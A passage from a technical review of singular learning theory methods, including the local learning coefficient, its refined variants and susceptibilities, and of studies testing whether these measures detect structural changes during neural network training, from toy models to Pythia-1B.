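The estimates are somewhat too high, but they increase as the structure changes from square to pentagon to hexagon. The difference between the last two rows is smaller than the spread between sampling chains.

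Chen and colleagues then tested the free energy formula directly. The hexagon's loss is 0.02055 lower than the pentagon's and its LLC is 1.5 higher. These two differences alone predict a switch from pentagons to hexagons at about 445 examples. The formula also has a constant term, which they approximated from the prior. Their prior favours small weights, and the hexagon needs larger ones, which adds 2.75 to its free energy and moves the predicted switch to 601 examples. When they sampled from the posterior at different dataset sizes and sorted the samples by shape, hexagons replaced pentagons between 600 and 700 examples. The formula predicts the switch well here, but only with a correction that nobody knows how to calculate for a large network.

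To study ordinary training, Chen and colleagues started 30 SGD runs near a square, with 1,000 training examples. Fewer than ten made any transition. In those runs, the loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped, and the estimated LLC jumped at each drop. In a second experiment, they started 400 runs from weights drawn from the posterior at a sample size of 100, and these runs also stayed for a while at the losses of the known solutions. Across the experiments, they list eight different transitions, and the estimated LLC rose in all of them.

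### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

From these results, Chen and colleagues proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that whenever training moves a network from one solution to another, there is a sample size at which the Bayesian posterior's concentration shifts between the same two solutions. This shift is the antecedent of the training transition. The converse need not hold, since SGD may never find a path between two solutions even when the posterior shifts between them.

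The hypothesis is about pairs of solutions, so it is weaker than it may sound. SGD sometimes moved from the pentagon to the pentagon with a constant guess. By the formula, the posterior starts to give the second more weight than the first at about 1,600 examples. By then the hexagon has long had a lower free energy than either, so the posterior never concentrates on the pentagon with a constant guess. SGD also made this move with only 1,000 training examples, where the plain pentagon still has the lower free energy of the two by the formula.

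For six of the eight observed transitions, the calculated free energy curves suggest an antecedent. For the other two, the antecedent would occur at such small sample sizes that small errors in the LLC or the constant could eliminate it, and Chen and colleagues call those cases inconclusive. Their posterior sampling most clearly confirmed the pentagon-to-hexagon transition, but they did not see SGD make it. So the best evidence for a Bayesian transition concerns a different pair of solutions from those in the training evidence. The hypothesis remains a conjecture for other networks.

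In a later paper, *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Anish Lakkapragada proposed that the time a transition takes depends exponentially on the change in free energy, as the rate of a chemical reaction depends on an energy barrier. He trained 60 superposition models and measured the time between transitions, which he detected from drops in the loss. The fitted line sloped upwards with one way of detecting transitions and downwards with another, and he judged the test inconclusive.

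Lakkapragada also tested 500 networks on addition modulo 53 (addition that starts again from zero at 53). Only 168 of them showed grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early and becomes accurate on new ones much later. Here the line had a consistent negative slope but explained little of the variation. Lakkapragada counts this as consistent with his hypothesis, although his printed formula gives a rising line if its inverse temperature is positive. The result is at best weak evidence that free energy predicts when a transition happens.

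### A general solution that gives way to a specialised one

The most important changes in structure for a safety monitor to catch are those that make a network worse outside its training data. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* examines one such change in a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters. The task resembles the regression task described earlier. Each problem has a hidden vector, now of eight numbers, and the network sees up to 16 examples. Here, though, the hidden vectors come from a fixed list, whose length the researchers varied from 1 to 32,768. They also trained a version with a new vector for every problem.

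The network can solve the task by memorising the list and working out which vector fits the examples, or by using ridge regression, a standard method that estimates any hidden vector from the examples, whether or not it is on the list. Memorising gives a lower training loss but fails on new vectors.

With up to 128 vectors, the trained networks behaved like the memorising solution. With 362 or more they behaved like ridge regression, and with 182 or 256 they were in between. For lists of 16 to 128 vectors, the loss on new vectors first fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again, so the network came close to the general method and then moved away from it.

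The researchers explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Ridge regression is equally complex however long the list is, while memorising a longer list should take a more complex network. The LLC estimates are broadly consistent with this. Among networks that memorised, the LLC rose with the length of the list and passed the value for ridge regression at about the lengths where the detour begins. The LLC levelled off above 32 vectors, which the researchers had not expected. They suspect that the trained networks may only partly implement the memorising solution.

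These are estimates for fully trained networks, and the value for ridge regression comes from separate runs. They support the explanation but don't show that an LLC curve from a single run would reveal when the switch happens. In theory, networks should eventually memorise any finite list, because memorising has the lower loss. In practice, networks with 362 or more vectors never stopped using ridge regression. The researchers list limited capacity, too little training and a real difference between Bayesian learning and SGD as possible reasons, but do not settle on one.

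### Why the coefficient falls

In both of these cases learning moves from simpler solutions to more complex ones, as researchers have also found in simplified linear networks. In grokking, it moves from more complex solutions to simpler ones. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network with 1,024 hidden units on addition modulo 53 and averaged the results over 100 seeds. The training loss fell sharply almost at once, while accuracy on new sums stayed low. The LLC rose to a peak and then declined while accuracy on new sums climbed and accuracy on the training sums barely moved. The researchers computed the LLC from training data alone, so a developer without a test set could have seen that the network was still changing.

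Cullen and colleagues interpret the fall in the LLC as a move from a complex, memorising solution to a simpler one that generalises. Their formulas do not establish this. For this network size, the formulas give an LLC of at most about 27,000 for the memorising solution and about 81,000 for a typical generalising solution, which would mean a rise. However, the two numbers are not comparable, because the formula for memorising treats the first layer as frozen and counts only the second. They also note that a solution that effectively uses fewer hidden units would have a lower LLC. The evidence for the fall is therefore the measured LLC curve.

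Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, describe a fall in the LLC whose cause is easier to see. They trained a transformer with one layer and two attention heads to sort lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. At each step, the heads have to find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the current one. Early in training, the two heads handled overlapping ranges of numbers. Later, as the LLC fell, they divided the numbers into separate ranges. The same thing happened without weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks weights, although the division was weaker and noisier.

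The reorganisation went further in a network trained on lists with smaller gaps between neighbouring numbers (2.2 on average instead of 4.7). One head covered less and less, until it stopped copying numbers and began to suppress them slightly, while the other did nearly all the sorting. The LLC fell more than in the first network and reached its minimum as the suppression began. This network was much worse at lists with wider gaps.

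The direction of change in the LLC therefore doesn't show whether a network is becoming more general. In grokking, the solution that works on new data has the lower LLC, but in sorting, the network with the lower LLC is the more specialised one. Lakkapragada also mentions a regression problem in which a memorising network had a lower LLC than a generalising one, though the two had different architectures. A developer could not conclude from a falling LLC that the model had found a cleaner and safer solution.

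The LLC can also fall because weights collapse to zero, which Hoogland and colleagues gave as part of the reason for the falls in their regression transformer. In the superposition model, for example, if the bias of one of the square's four inputs becomes strongly negative, the output for that input goes dead, which frees its weights. The estimated LLC drops from 5.3 for the full square to about 3.0 with one dead output, 1.7 with two, 1.0 with three and zero with all four. Each dead output reduces accuracy in that model, but in a larger network, weights that no longer contribute to its output can collapse with almost no effect on the loss.

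A free energy formula that includes only loss and LLC does not predict such falls, because from the start it favours a solution that is simpler and fits at least as well. Adding the constant term can explain them. Suppose two solutions have the same loss, but the simpler one has an LLC lower by 10 and a constant higher by 50, perhaps because it needs larger weights. The formula then favours the simpler solution only once 10·log n exceeds 50, at about 148 examples. *Dynamics of Transient Structure* acknowledges that its trade-off between loss and complexity cannot account for grokking without smaller terms like this constant.

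Even this does not explain the delay in grokking, because the training set there has a fixed size. Cullen and colleagues therefore use the theory to explain which of several solutions with near-zero loss is preferred, and the dynamics of optimisation to explain when training reaches it. They do not give a complete account of the connection.

### Gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling

One objection is that SGD follows a single path from a particular starting point for a limited time, so it may never reach a region that the posterior favours. The missing pentagon-to-hexagon transition is an example. Earlier work derived a link between SGD and Bayesian sampling by assuming that the loss near a minimum is a sum of squares, an assumption that singular learning theory drops.

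Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to repair the link between SGD and the Bayesian posterior. They model SGD late in training as diffusion through a porous material, where a particle slows down because it can move only through the gaps. The LLC describes how much low-loss space surrounds a point, and the spectral dimension describes how much of that space SGD reaches over time. From these they derive the distribution that SGD settles into within a region, which is a version of the Bayesian posterior that gives less weight to places that are hard to reach.

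The derivation assumes large batches, weights near a critical point and a diffusion speed described by a single number. It also requires the LLC to be roughly constant across the region, which Hennick and De Baerdemacker expect to hold away from phase transitions. Their result could justify Bayesian reasoning about a plateau, but it does not predict when a network will leave the plateau or where it will go next.

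Detection depends little on the Bayesian link, because a new structure only has to change the geometry of the loss by a measurable amount. The LLC describes the loss around a checkpoint, however training got there, and Cullen and colleagues use it that way, without treating training time as sample size. The Bayesian link matters for prediction, for instance if a developer wanted to know in advance that a general solution would give way to a specialised one.

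### False alarms and misses

The clearest case of the LLC missing a structural change is in the list-sorting network. The stage in which both heads copy overlapping ranges is distinct in their circuits, but the LLC is nearly flat throughout it. Urdshals and Urdshals say they would not have defined this stage if they had placed boundaries only at the peaks and troughs of their measures, without looking at the circuits. The LLC might also miss a change in the superposition model. The hexagon and the pentagon with a constant guess have exactly the same LLC, so moving from the pentagon to the hexagon would leave no net change in it, although the network would have learned to represent another input. The move would still be visible in the loss.

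The LLC has also fallen where no change in structure was confirmed. Urdshals and Urdshals trained a network with a single head, which cannot divide the numbers between heads. Its LLC still fell slightly, and they don't identify a change in structure that would explain it. In the grokking networks, the LLC kept falling after accuracy on both old and new sums had levelled off. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay was simplifying the internal representation, but they did not examine the representation, so this may or may not be a false alarm.

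Some changes in the estimated LLC come from the sampler. In the superposition runs, the estimate sometimes went below zero because the chain had escaped to a solution with lower loss. Chen and colleagues could prevent this with step sizes up to a hundred times smaller for the most degenerate solutions, but only because they knew which solution they were sampling around. During a training run, they had to keep one setting throughout.

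## Refined coefficients for single components and chosen data

The LLC of a whole network can hide a change that involves only one attention head or matters for only a few texts. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* introduces a weight-refined LLC, which describes one component, such as a single head, and a data-refined LLC, which describes the network on a chosen dataset. Researchers can combine the two to measure, for example, one head on computer code or on questions about the model itself.

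### Freezing weights and changing data

To compute a weight-refined LLC, researchers split the weights into those of the component, v, and all the others, u. They freeze u at its checkpoint values u* and vary only v. The volume definition stays the same, except that it counts nearly perfect settings of v alone. To refine by data, they replace the loss ℓ with ℓ′, the average loss on the chosen dataset.

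The sampler needs only small changes. With both refinements, each SGLD step becomes

v ← v − (h/2) · ( nβ · ∇ᵥℓ′ₘ(u*, v) + γ · (v − v*) ) + noise

In practice, the researchers compute an ordinary step and project it onto the component, which means that they discard the movement of every other weight. They draw the batches from the chosen dataset and also measure the rise in loss on it:

refined LLC estimate = nβ · (mean of ℓ′(u*, v) over the samples − ℓ′(u*, v*))

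The definition assumes that the checkpoint is a minimum of the loss, and changing the data makes this even less likely. There is no reason to expect a network trained on mixed text to be at a minimum of its loss on code alone, because a nearby setting of the weights may predict code better and prose worse. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, analyze a single weight w with loss ½(w − b)² when the checkpoint is at w = 0 instead of at the minimum b. The sampler drifts towards b, the loss falls, and the estimate becomes negative if b is large enough. With nβ = 30 and γ = 200, the settings used for the attention heads, this happens when b exceeds about 0.13.

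### Why component coefficients do not add up

Suppose two components have one weight each, u and v, and the loss is (uv − 1)². At the solution u = v = 1, freezing v leaves the loss (u − 1)², so the LLC of u is 1/2. By symmetry, the LLC of v is also 1/2. If both weights vary, a smaller v can make up for a larger u, and the loss is zero along the whole curve uv = 1. The settings with loss below ε form a strip around this curve whose width is proportional to √ε, so the LLC of the two components together is also 1/2, although their separate LLCs add up to 1. The data constrain only the product of the weights, so adding the two LLCs counts that constraint twice.

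The LLC of several components together can also exceed the sum of their separate LLCs. Ji and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs a + b − ab, with a = b = 1. If either weight stays at 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of the other, so each weight on its own has an LLC of zero. If both vary, the squared error is (a − 1)²(b − 1)², and the LLC is 1/2. Each weight is a backup for the other, so a researcher who measured or removed them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though removing both reduces the output to zero. If a network had such a backup for some ability, researchers would have to measure the right group of components together to detect it.

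### Sixteen heads in a small language model

The researchers tested the refined LLC on the two-layer language model and training run from the earlier study of developmental stages. To find out independently what each of the model's 16 attention heads does, they ablated each head by replacing its output with its average. From a pool of 100,000 samples, they then collected the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. A program checked whether these tokens completed a repeated sequence, a pair of brackets or a common phrase, and the researchers inspected many cases by hand.

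| Type of head | First layer | Second layer | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | 0 | attends to the token before the current one |
| Current-token | 1 | 0 | attends almost only to the current token; purpose unclear |
| Induction | 0 | 2 | continues a sequence seen earlier in the text |
| Multigram | 5 | 6 | predicts common sequences, including ones with gaps, such as "prevent … from" |

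The weight-refined LLC curves of the heads look alike at the beginning of training and then diverge. The researchers grouped the curves by similarity with clustering algorithms, without using the head types in the table. In the second layer, all four algorithms separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. With more clusters, the multigram heads split into pairs. One pair was the two heads that specialise in closing brackets and in paired constructions such as "neither … nor". Another division did not correspond to any obvious difference in what the heads do. The clusters matched the head types less closely in the first layer, where one multigram head was initially grouped with the previous-token and current-token heads.

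Among the multigram heads, those with higher coefficients had memorised more distinct sequences. Heads that do induction or bracket matching, which a short rule can describe, had lower coefficients. This makes sense because one rule is enough to close brackets in any text, while completing phrases from news articles requires a head to store each phrase.

The researchers trained three more networks from different random seeds. Two of the four runs produced two previous-token heads and two induction heads, and the other two produced one of each. Clusters fitted to the first run sorted most heads in the others correctly, but the mistakes included putting a previous-token head in the current-token cluster. In some runs, the LLC of the whole network did not dip between the n-gram and induction stages, although Hoogland and colleagues, who used slightly different sampler settings, had found this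 dip in all five of their runs. The coefficients of the multigram heads began to fall after the n-gram stage in every run, so in this case the curves for single heads were more consistent than the curve for the whole network.

### Two induction heads that differ on code

Code often repeats variable names and bits of syntax, but contains few of the phrases common in prose. The researchers therefore predicted that the induction heads would have higher coefficients on code than on ordinary text, and that heads specialised in multigrams that are rare in code would have lower ones. Measurements on GitHub code confirmed both predictions.

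The refined coefficients also showed a difference between the two induction heads that the researchers had not predicted. The heads are labelled 1:6 and 1:7, for layer and head, both counted from zero. Their coefficients on ordinary text were nearly identical at the end of training, but on code the coefficient of 1:6 was much higher, which suggested that 1:6 had specialised in the kinds of repetition found in code. The researchers then looked at the texts where ablating each head did the most damage. The texts for 1:6 contained more punctuation and special characters, while those for 1:7 looked more like ordinary prose. This supports the idea that 1:6 had specialised, though the comparison rests on reading examples rather than on a score.

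The curves on code also show that the two heads developed at different times, with 1:7 several thousand steps ahead of 1:6. To check this, the researchers ablated one head at a time at every checkpoint and measured how well the network used its context with the other head intact. The improvement that depended on each head coincided with the peak in that head's coefficient on code. The stages based on the whole network's LLC had both heads forming in a single stage, from 8,500 to 17,000 steps.

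Changing the data without isolating a component revealed much less. The researchers measured the LLC of the whole network on children's stories, encyclopedia text, abstracts from four scientific fields and several human languages. The curves were mostly the original curve shifted up or down, and only those for programming languages stood out. Measuring the whole network on a narrow topic may therefore mostly show its general development.

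### A new circuit for multigrams

The chosen data can also come from another network. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer, which learns simple multigrams but cannot learn those that need heads in two layers to work together. They then replaced the usual loss with the KL divergence between the predictions of the one-layer and two-layer networks, which measures how far apart those predictions are. On this loss, a head's refined coefficient should reflect how much its weights are tied to simple multigrams.

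At first, the heads' coefficients on this loss resembled their coefficients on ordinary text. Starting in the stage between 6,500 and 8,500 steps, the coefficients for simple multigrams fell relative to those for ordinary text. Some of the largest relative drops were in the first-layer multigram heads, which surprised the researchers because ablation indicated that these heads mainly predicted multigrams throughout training.

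They suspected that the first-layer heads were switching from predicting simple multigrams to supporting second-layer heads in predicting more complicated ones. The examples fit this account. At 8,500 steps, head 0:0 predicted "ago" in phrases such as "years ago", but by the end of training head 1:0 had taken over. Ablating head 0:7 at 8,500 steps damaged the prediction of words such as "transactions" and "transformation". Ablating it at the end of training damaged the prediction of closing brackets and quotation marks, which head 1:5 also specialises in.

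A more direct test used artificial sentences with brackets. The researchers ablated the first-layer multigram heads only along the path to head 1:5. This raised the loss on nested brackets from about the time they had predicted, but had little effect on brackets without nesting by the end of training. Judging by the weights, the multigram heads in the two layers also became more strongly connected between steps 8,500 and 17,000. The researchers call these connected heads the multigram circuit.

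Hoogland and colleagues had found stage boundaries and then looked for known changes that matched them. Here, a change in the refined LLC suggested a structure that nobody had described in this network, and other methods then provided evidence for it. Developers would need the same kind of clue to find a mechanism they did not already know how to look for. But the fall in the coefficients stood out only because ablation had already shown what the first-layer heads did.

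### Comparison with curvature and ablation

Tuning and estimating refined coefficients takes a lot of computation, so a simpler measure would be useful. The researchers compared them with the trace of the Hessian (the total curvature of the loss). For the whole network, the trace showed the boundaries at 900 and 8,500 steps but not the one at 6,500, and it kept rising after 17,000 steps, when the LLC had almost levelled off. For single heads, it distinguished induction head 1:7 by its late peak, but the curve for 1:6 could be mistaken for that of a multigram head. On code, the traces were too noisy to interpret. The trace of the closely related Fisher information matrix gave similar but noisier results. The researchers also tried the Hessian's rank, the number of directions with non-zero curvature, but the results depended on an arbitrary cut-off for zero.

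Ablation compared better with the refined LLC. The researchers replaced a head's output with zero, with its average, or with its output for a different text. These methods clearly distinguished the previous-token heads and induction head 1:7, while the refined LLC was better at distinguishing 1:6 and the current-token head. Ablation also showed that head 0:0 behaved unlike the other multigram heads for much of training. Around 8,500 steps this head mostly attended to spaces, but its LLC curve had much the same shape as theirs. Ablation usually takes less compute, but the researchers consider the methods complementary because ablation changes a component's output and the refined LLC measures the effect of changing its weights.

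At the end of training, ranking heads by the effect of replacing their output with their output on another text gave almost the same order as ranking them by refined LLC. Hessian traces gave a similar order. The refined LLC therefore adds little to a ranking of heads by importance in a finished network. Its main advantage in this study is the shape of its curves over training.

### What the curves cannot supply

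The researchers write that they could not have confidently clustered the heads using only the coefficients from the end of training, so the method needs checkpoints from the whole run. It also needs human judgement, because the researchers chose the number of clusters by looking at the curves, and the standard scores for judging a clustering did not work well with only eight heads per layer.

Clustering the curves groups the heads but does not show what they do. Without earlier research on induction heads, the researchers would have known that two second-layer heads developed differently from the other six, but not that those two continue repeated sequences. The multigram category is largely for heads left over after the better-known types are identified.

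The true LLC of a transformer is unknown, so nobody can check the size of the estimates. The researchers mainly trust their ordering. If one head has a higher estimate than another, they expect its true coefficient to be higher too, but they do not claim that a head with an estimate of 20 is twice as complex as one with an estimate of 10.

### Tests in larger models

Timaeus has also estimated the LLC in larger networks. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, 2025) compared LLC estimates for models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with how well various methods could compress them. The models came from Pythia, a family of openly released language models with saved checkpoints, and those with higher estimates were harder to compress. The comparison does not show whether the coefficient of a single component reflects the component's role.

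Ji and colleagues studied this question in Pythia-1B. They measured all 144 of its components, 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs (blocks of neurons, one in each layer), at 154 checkpoints. A head has about 2.1 million weights and an MLP about 33.6 million. The task was to predict the closing bracket in strings of nested brackets, such as "( [ ] )". Before comparing anything with the geometry, they used ablation and related methods to identify a circuit of 26 components that keeps track of open brackets and produces the matching closing bracket. As a check, they removed the part of the network's internal signal that encodes the open brackets. The share of correct closing brackets fell from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent, whereas removing random parts of the same size left it between 58.4 and 62.6 per cent.

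They measured loss as the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, which makes every checkpoint an exact minimum. They found that standard SGLD settings moved the weights by several times their typical size and changed the model's predictions, so they restricted their samples to weights that left the predictions nearly unchanged. Within this region, curvature accounted for almost all of the estimate. At one typical setting, the leading correction beyond curvature was about 0.03 per cent of the estimate. The refined coefficient then amounts to a count of the directions in which the loss rises steeply enough for the data to constrain the weights.

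At the final checkpoint, the estimated coefficients ranked the 144 components in roughly the same order as ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The comparison over time matters more for detection. Ji and colleagues tested whether a component's count of constrained directions changed at the same checkpoints as the effect of ablating it, after adjusting for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The median correlation was 0.47 for the 118 components outside the circuit but only 0.09 for the 26 inside it.

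They conclude that the circuit components grew stronger mainly in directions that the data had already constrained. Suppose a component's weight θ is 1 and its loss is ½s²(θ − 1)², where s is how strongly the output depends on it. The LLC is 1/2 for any nonzero s, but setting the weight to zero raises the loss by s²/2, which grows from 0.5 to 50 as s grows from 1 to 10. The refined LLC could thus miss a mechanism that is becoming much more influential. The total curvature does grow with s, and its changes followed those in ablation effects more closely, with a median correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was about as high when they paired each component with the typical ablation curve of all components, so most of it reflects a trend across the whole model.

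The eight heads in the first layer are an example of components that back each other up. Ablating all eight together did far more damage than the total from ablating each one alone, but their joint LLC estimate was 5.8 per cent below the sum of their separate estimates. Changes in the heads' summed curvature correlated with the summed effects of the single ablations (0.71) but not with the effect of the joint ablation (0.03).

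These results come from one model, Pythia-1B, and one artificial task, which it learns gradually and only partially. When Ji and colleagues repeated the ranking at the final checkpoint with brackets in natural text, where they had not identified the circuit, the correlation between coefficients and ablation effects fell from 0.64 to 0.16.

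## Susceptibilities: which data patterns each component responds to

Researchers must choose a dataset to compute a data-refined LLC, and a whole topic is usually too broad. Susceptibilities work at the level of single tokens. They measure how strongly a component responds to a small change in the data distribution, such as a slight increase in how often one word follows a particular passage. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took the idea from physics, where a material's magnetic susceptibility describes how its magnetisation responds to an external field.

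### One component and one token

Write x for a stretch of text, called the context, and y for the token that follows it. Let ℓ_xy(w) be the loss on this one prediction with weights w, and L(w) the average loss over the training distribution. As with the refined LLC, v stands for the weights of the component C and u for all the others, frozen at u*. The observable, the quantity whose response the researchers measure, is the rise in average loss when only the component's weights move:

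φ_C(w) = L(u*, v) − L(u*, v*)

Its average over the localized posterior, multiplied by nβ, is the weight-refined LLC estimate. The per-token susceptibility is

χ_xy = −Cov( φ_C(w), ℓ_xy(w) − L(w) )

The covariance is taken over weights sampled from the localized posterior. It equals the average of the product of the two quantities minus the product of their averages, so it is positive when they tend to be high together.

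To derive the formula, suppose a tiny share h of the training distribution is replaced by copies of this one example. The loss becomes L + h·(ℓ_xy − L), which multiplies each weight setting's probability under the localized posterior by exp(−nβ·h·(ℓ_xy − L)). For small h, this factor is about 1 − nβ·h·(ℓ_xy − L). After renormalisation, the average of φ_C shifts by −nβ·h times the covariance, and dividing by nβ·h gives the susceptibility. Researchers can therefore estimate the response to changed data from samples they drew on the original data, and reuse those samples to test many thousands of tokens. The susceptibility is roughly the rate at which the component's refined LLC would change if the example became more common.

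Suppose the checkpoint has an average loss of 4, and the sampler draws three settings of one head's weights with average losses of 5, 6 and 7. The observable's values are then 1, 2 and 3. The table gives invented losses for three tokens at the same three settings.

| Token | Loss on the three samples | Loss minus average loss | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the head helps to predict | 5, 7, 9 | 0, 1, 2 | −0.67 |
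| One the head does not affect | 6, 6, 6 | 1, 0, −1 | +0.67 |
| One the head makes less likely | 7, 6, 5 | 2, 0, −2 | +1.33 |

For the token that the head helps to predict, the products of the observable and the relative loss are 0, 2 and 6, which average 2.67. The two quantities average 2 and 1, so the product of their averages is 2. The covariance is the difference, 0.67, so the susceptibility is −0.67.

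Baker and colleagues call a negative value "expression" because moving the head's weights in a way that hurts the network overall hurts this prediction even more, as one would expect if the head helps to make it. They call a positive value "suppression" because the same movement tends to make the token more likely. The middle row shows that a positive value can also occur when the head has nothing to do with the token, because the token's loss does not rise with the average. Before interpreting the sign, they subtract each head's mean over all tokens, so zero means the token is average for that head, not that the head ignores it.

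According to the theory, the response to a whole dataset is the average of the responses to its tokens. Baker and colleagues checked this by measuring both for every head and dataset. The two had a correlation of 0.958, and the fitted line had a slope of 9.79, compared with the 10 expected from their set-up.

### The induction circuit in a response matrix

Each token in its context gets a response vector with one susceptibility per attention head, which makes 16 entries in the two-layer language model. Two tokens have similar vectors if the same heads express and suppress them. Stacking the vectors gives a matrix with a row for each token and a column for each head.

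Baker and colleagues built such matrices for each layer of the model's final checkpoint, using 20,000 tokens from each data source, including code, patents, legal opinions and corporate emails. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which the rows vary most. Each axis links a pattern in the data, shown by the tokens that lie far out on it, to the heads that contribute most to it.

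| Axis | Share of variance (first layer / second layer) | Tokens far out on the axis | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word boundaries | 95.3% / 99.1% | word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets against word starts and spaces | all heads alike |
| Induction | 1.8% / 0.4% | word endings against repeated sequences | the previous-token, current-token and induction heads against the rest |
| Brackets | 0.7% / 0.1% | closing brackets at one end | includes three heads known to match brackets |

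The induction axis separates exactly the five heads that earlier work assigned to the induction circuit, counting the current-token head, from the other eleven. By the sign convention, the circuit expresses repeated sequences and the other heads suppress them. The same separation appeared in all four networks trained from different seeds. The analysis had no information about what any head does, so it is a fair test of whether the response vectors contain the circuit. Recognising the axis as induction still depended on knowing the heads and on a definition of induction tokens. An induction token is the second token of a pair that has already appeared in the text, where the second rarely follows the first in general.

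The axis of interest accounts for less than two per cent of the variance, and nearly all the rest lies along an axis on which the heads behave alike. Baker and colleagues interpret that dominant axis as the network's division of text into words. The estimator may account for part of the dominant axis's size. They average φ_C, and its product with the relative loss, over samples in which only the head varies, but they average the relative loss itself over samples in which the whole network varies. This last average is the same for every head, so it adds a multiple of one shared pattern to every column of the matrix.

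The responses contain information that simpler measurements miss. For single tokens, they barely correlated with the rise in loss after ablating the head, as would also happen if they were mostly noise. But in a legal text, one head's responses identified the repeated sequences, while the ablation differences and token losses did not. The responses also depend on context. One first-layer head responded positively to "to" as an English word and negatively to the same token inside a LaTeX command for an arrow.

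### Following the responses through training

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, computed response vectors for the same model at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900, close to boundaries found from the LLC curve. They sorted tokens into eight hand-defined categories, such as word endings, numbers, delimiters and induction tokens, and averaged the responses in each category to get a curve for every head and category over the whole run.

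At step 900 the categories were barely distinct. The average response to induction tokens was small and negative until about step 2,000, then rose slowly, and then quickly starting sometime before step 10,000. The slow rise began several thousand steps before the LLC stages in which the previous-token and induction heads form, around when the heads began to connect in the weights. A detector should give this sort of early sign, but the researchers already knew where to look, as they did with those early connections.

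The induction axis's share of the variance among induction tokens also grew, from 2.3 per cent at step 9,000 to 6.4 per cent at step 17,500. In this study, which put both layers into one matrix, the axis separated the heads less cleanly. It mostly separated the first layer from the second, and the heads in the circuit stood out only when compared with other heads in their own layer.

To look for structure that nobody had defined in advance, the researchers mapped the vectors in two dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm that places points close together if they are neighbours in the original space. The map of the final checkpoint is long and thin because one axis dominates, and the token categories form bands along it. One group of spacing tokens, which the researchers call the spacing fin, sticks out from the side. It consists of spaces and newlines that follow long runs of other spacing characters.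 The runs get longer towards the edge, in some cases reaching several hundred characters.

The average response to spacing tokens began to fall at about step 1,000. By step 9,000, the tokens that follow long runs of spacing characters had separated from the rest of the map, and they rejoined it in two places later in training. The fin suggests that the network learns to count spacing characters, or at least to tell short runs from long ones, but how it does this is still unknown. Nobody had described this structure before, although several studies had analysed the same model. It does not seem to belong to a small set of heads, so it would have been easy to miss in a search through the refined LLCs of single heads.

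UMAP can distort large distances and make groups look equally dense when they are not, so the shape of a UMAP plot is weak evidence. Wang and colleagues restricted their claims to large features that depend on which points are near each other. For instance, the group at step 9,000 stayed separate when they changed UMAP's number of neighbours from 45 to 125. The same token categories also occupied similar places in the maps of four networks trained from different seeds. The fin may be prominent because the model's small vocabulary often represents the space before a word as a separate token. A network with another tokenizer might lack a comparable structure.

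### Why a response grows when the model learns a pattern

Response vectors could detect when a model learns a pattern if a component's response to that pattern were small before the model learned it and large afterwards. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It treats the true probabilities of each next token in each context as a table and applies singular value decomposition, which breaks the table into a sum of simple patterns called modes. Each mode links a group of contexts to a group of continuations.

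Suppose that in half of the contexts ending in a full stop, the next token is a capitalised word with probability 0.9 and a newline with probability 0.1, and that in the other half these probabilities are reversed. The decomposition gives a uniform mode, which assigns both continuations probability 0.5 in every context, and a contrast mode, which adds 0.4 to the more likely continuation in each context and subtracts 0.4 from the other. A model could learn the uniform mode without distinguishing the two kinds of context.

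Gordon and colleagues show that the response vector of any token splits along the modes:

χ_xy = Σ s_αβ(xy) · χ_αβ − constant

The index α runs over patterns in the contexts and β over patterns in the continuations. The propensity s_αβ(xy) measures how much that pair of patterns accounts for y following x, and depends only on the data. The vector χ_αβ is the model's response to the pair and does not depend on the particular token. The constant makes the average response over the data zero.

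In the full-stop example, suppose one capitalised word follows each kind of context. The two words have propensities of opposite sign for the contrast mode, say +1 and −1. If two heads do not yet respond to this mode, its response vector is (0, 0), and the two words have the same response, ignoring all other differences. If the heads later develop a response of (−3, 1) to the mode, the first word's vector shifts by (−3, 1) and the second's by (3, −1), so the vectors now differ by (6, −2). In general, the model's responses separate two examples only along modes that the model has learned to respond to.

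The decomposition is a theorem, but the claim about training is an expectation. Gordon and colleagues support it with the induction and delimiter curves of the earlier studies, which start small and grow as the network develops. Because the true probabilities of natural text are unknown, they cannot compute its modes and instead infer them from groups of tokens with similar responses.

For other susceptibilities, a response near zero can be a sign of successful learning. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 15 million parameters on 16 by 16 grids of occupied and empty sites, in which occupied sites always form a connected path from bottom to top. The training data mixed grids of different densities. Early in training, the response of the model's loss to a change in density was negative for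 sparse grids and positive for dense ones. It then decayed towards zero at every density as the model learned to predict them all. This does not contradict the expectation about modes, because the observable was the loss of the whole network rather than of one component, but it shows that the rule depends on what one measures.

Hitchcock and colleagues also trained a transformer to predict the motion of grains in a box, where no parameter like density describes the data. They introduced a parameter h by choosing a physically meaningful quantity ψ and reweighting each state in proportion to exp(h·ψ), so that a positive h makes states with a high ψ more common. The susceptibility changed sign at about the point in training when the network learned to resolve collisions. A detector might therefore need to look for sign changes as well as growth. The method is also useful beyond physics, because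 ψ can be any suitable score that researchers can compute for each example, such as how much a text resembles a test.

### Hundreds of clusters in a larger model

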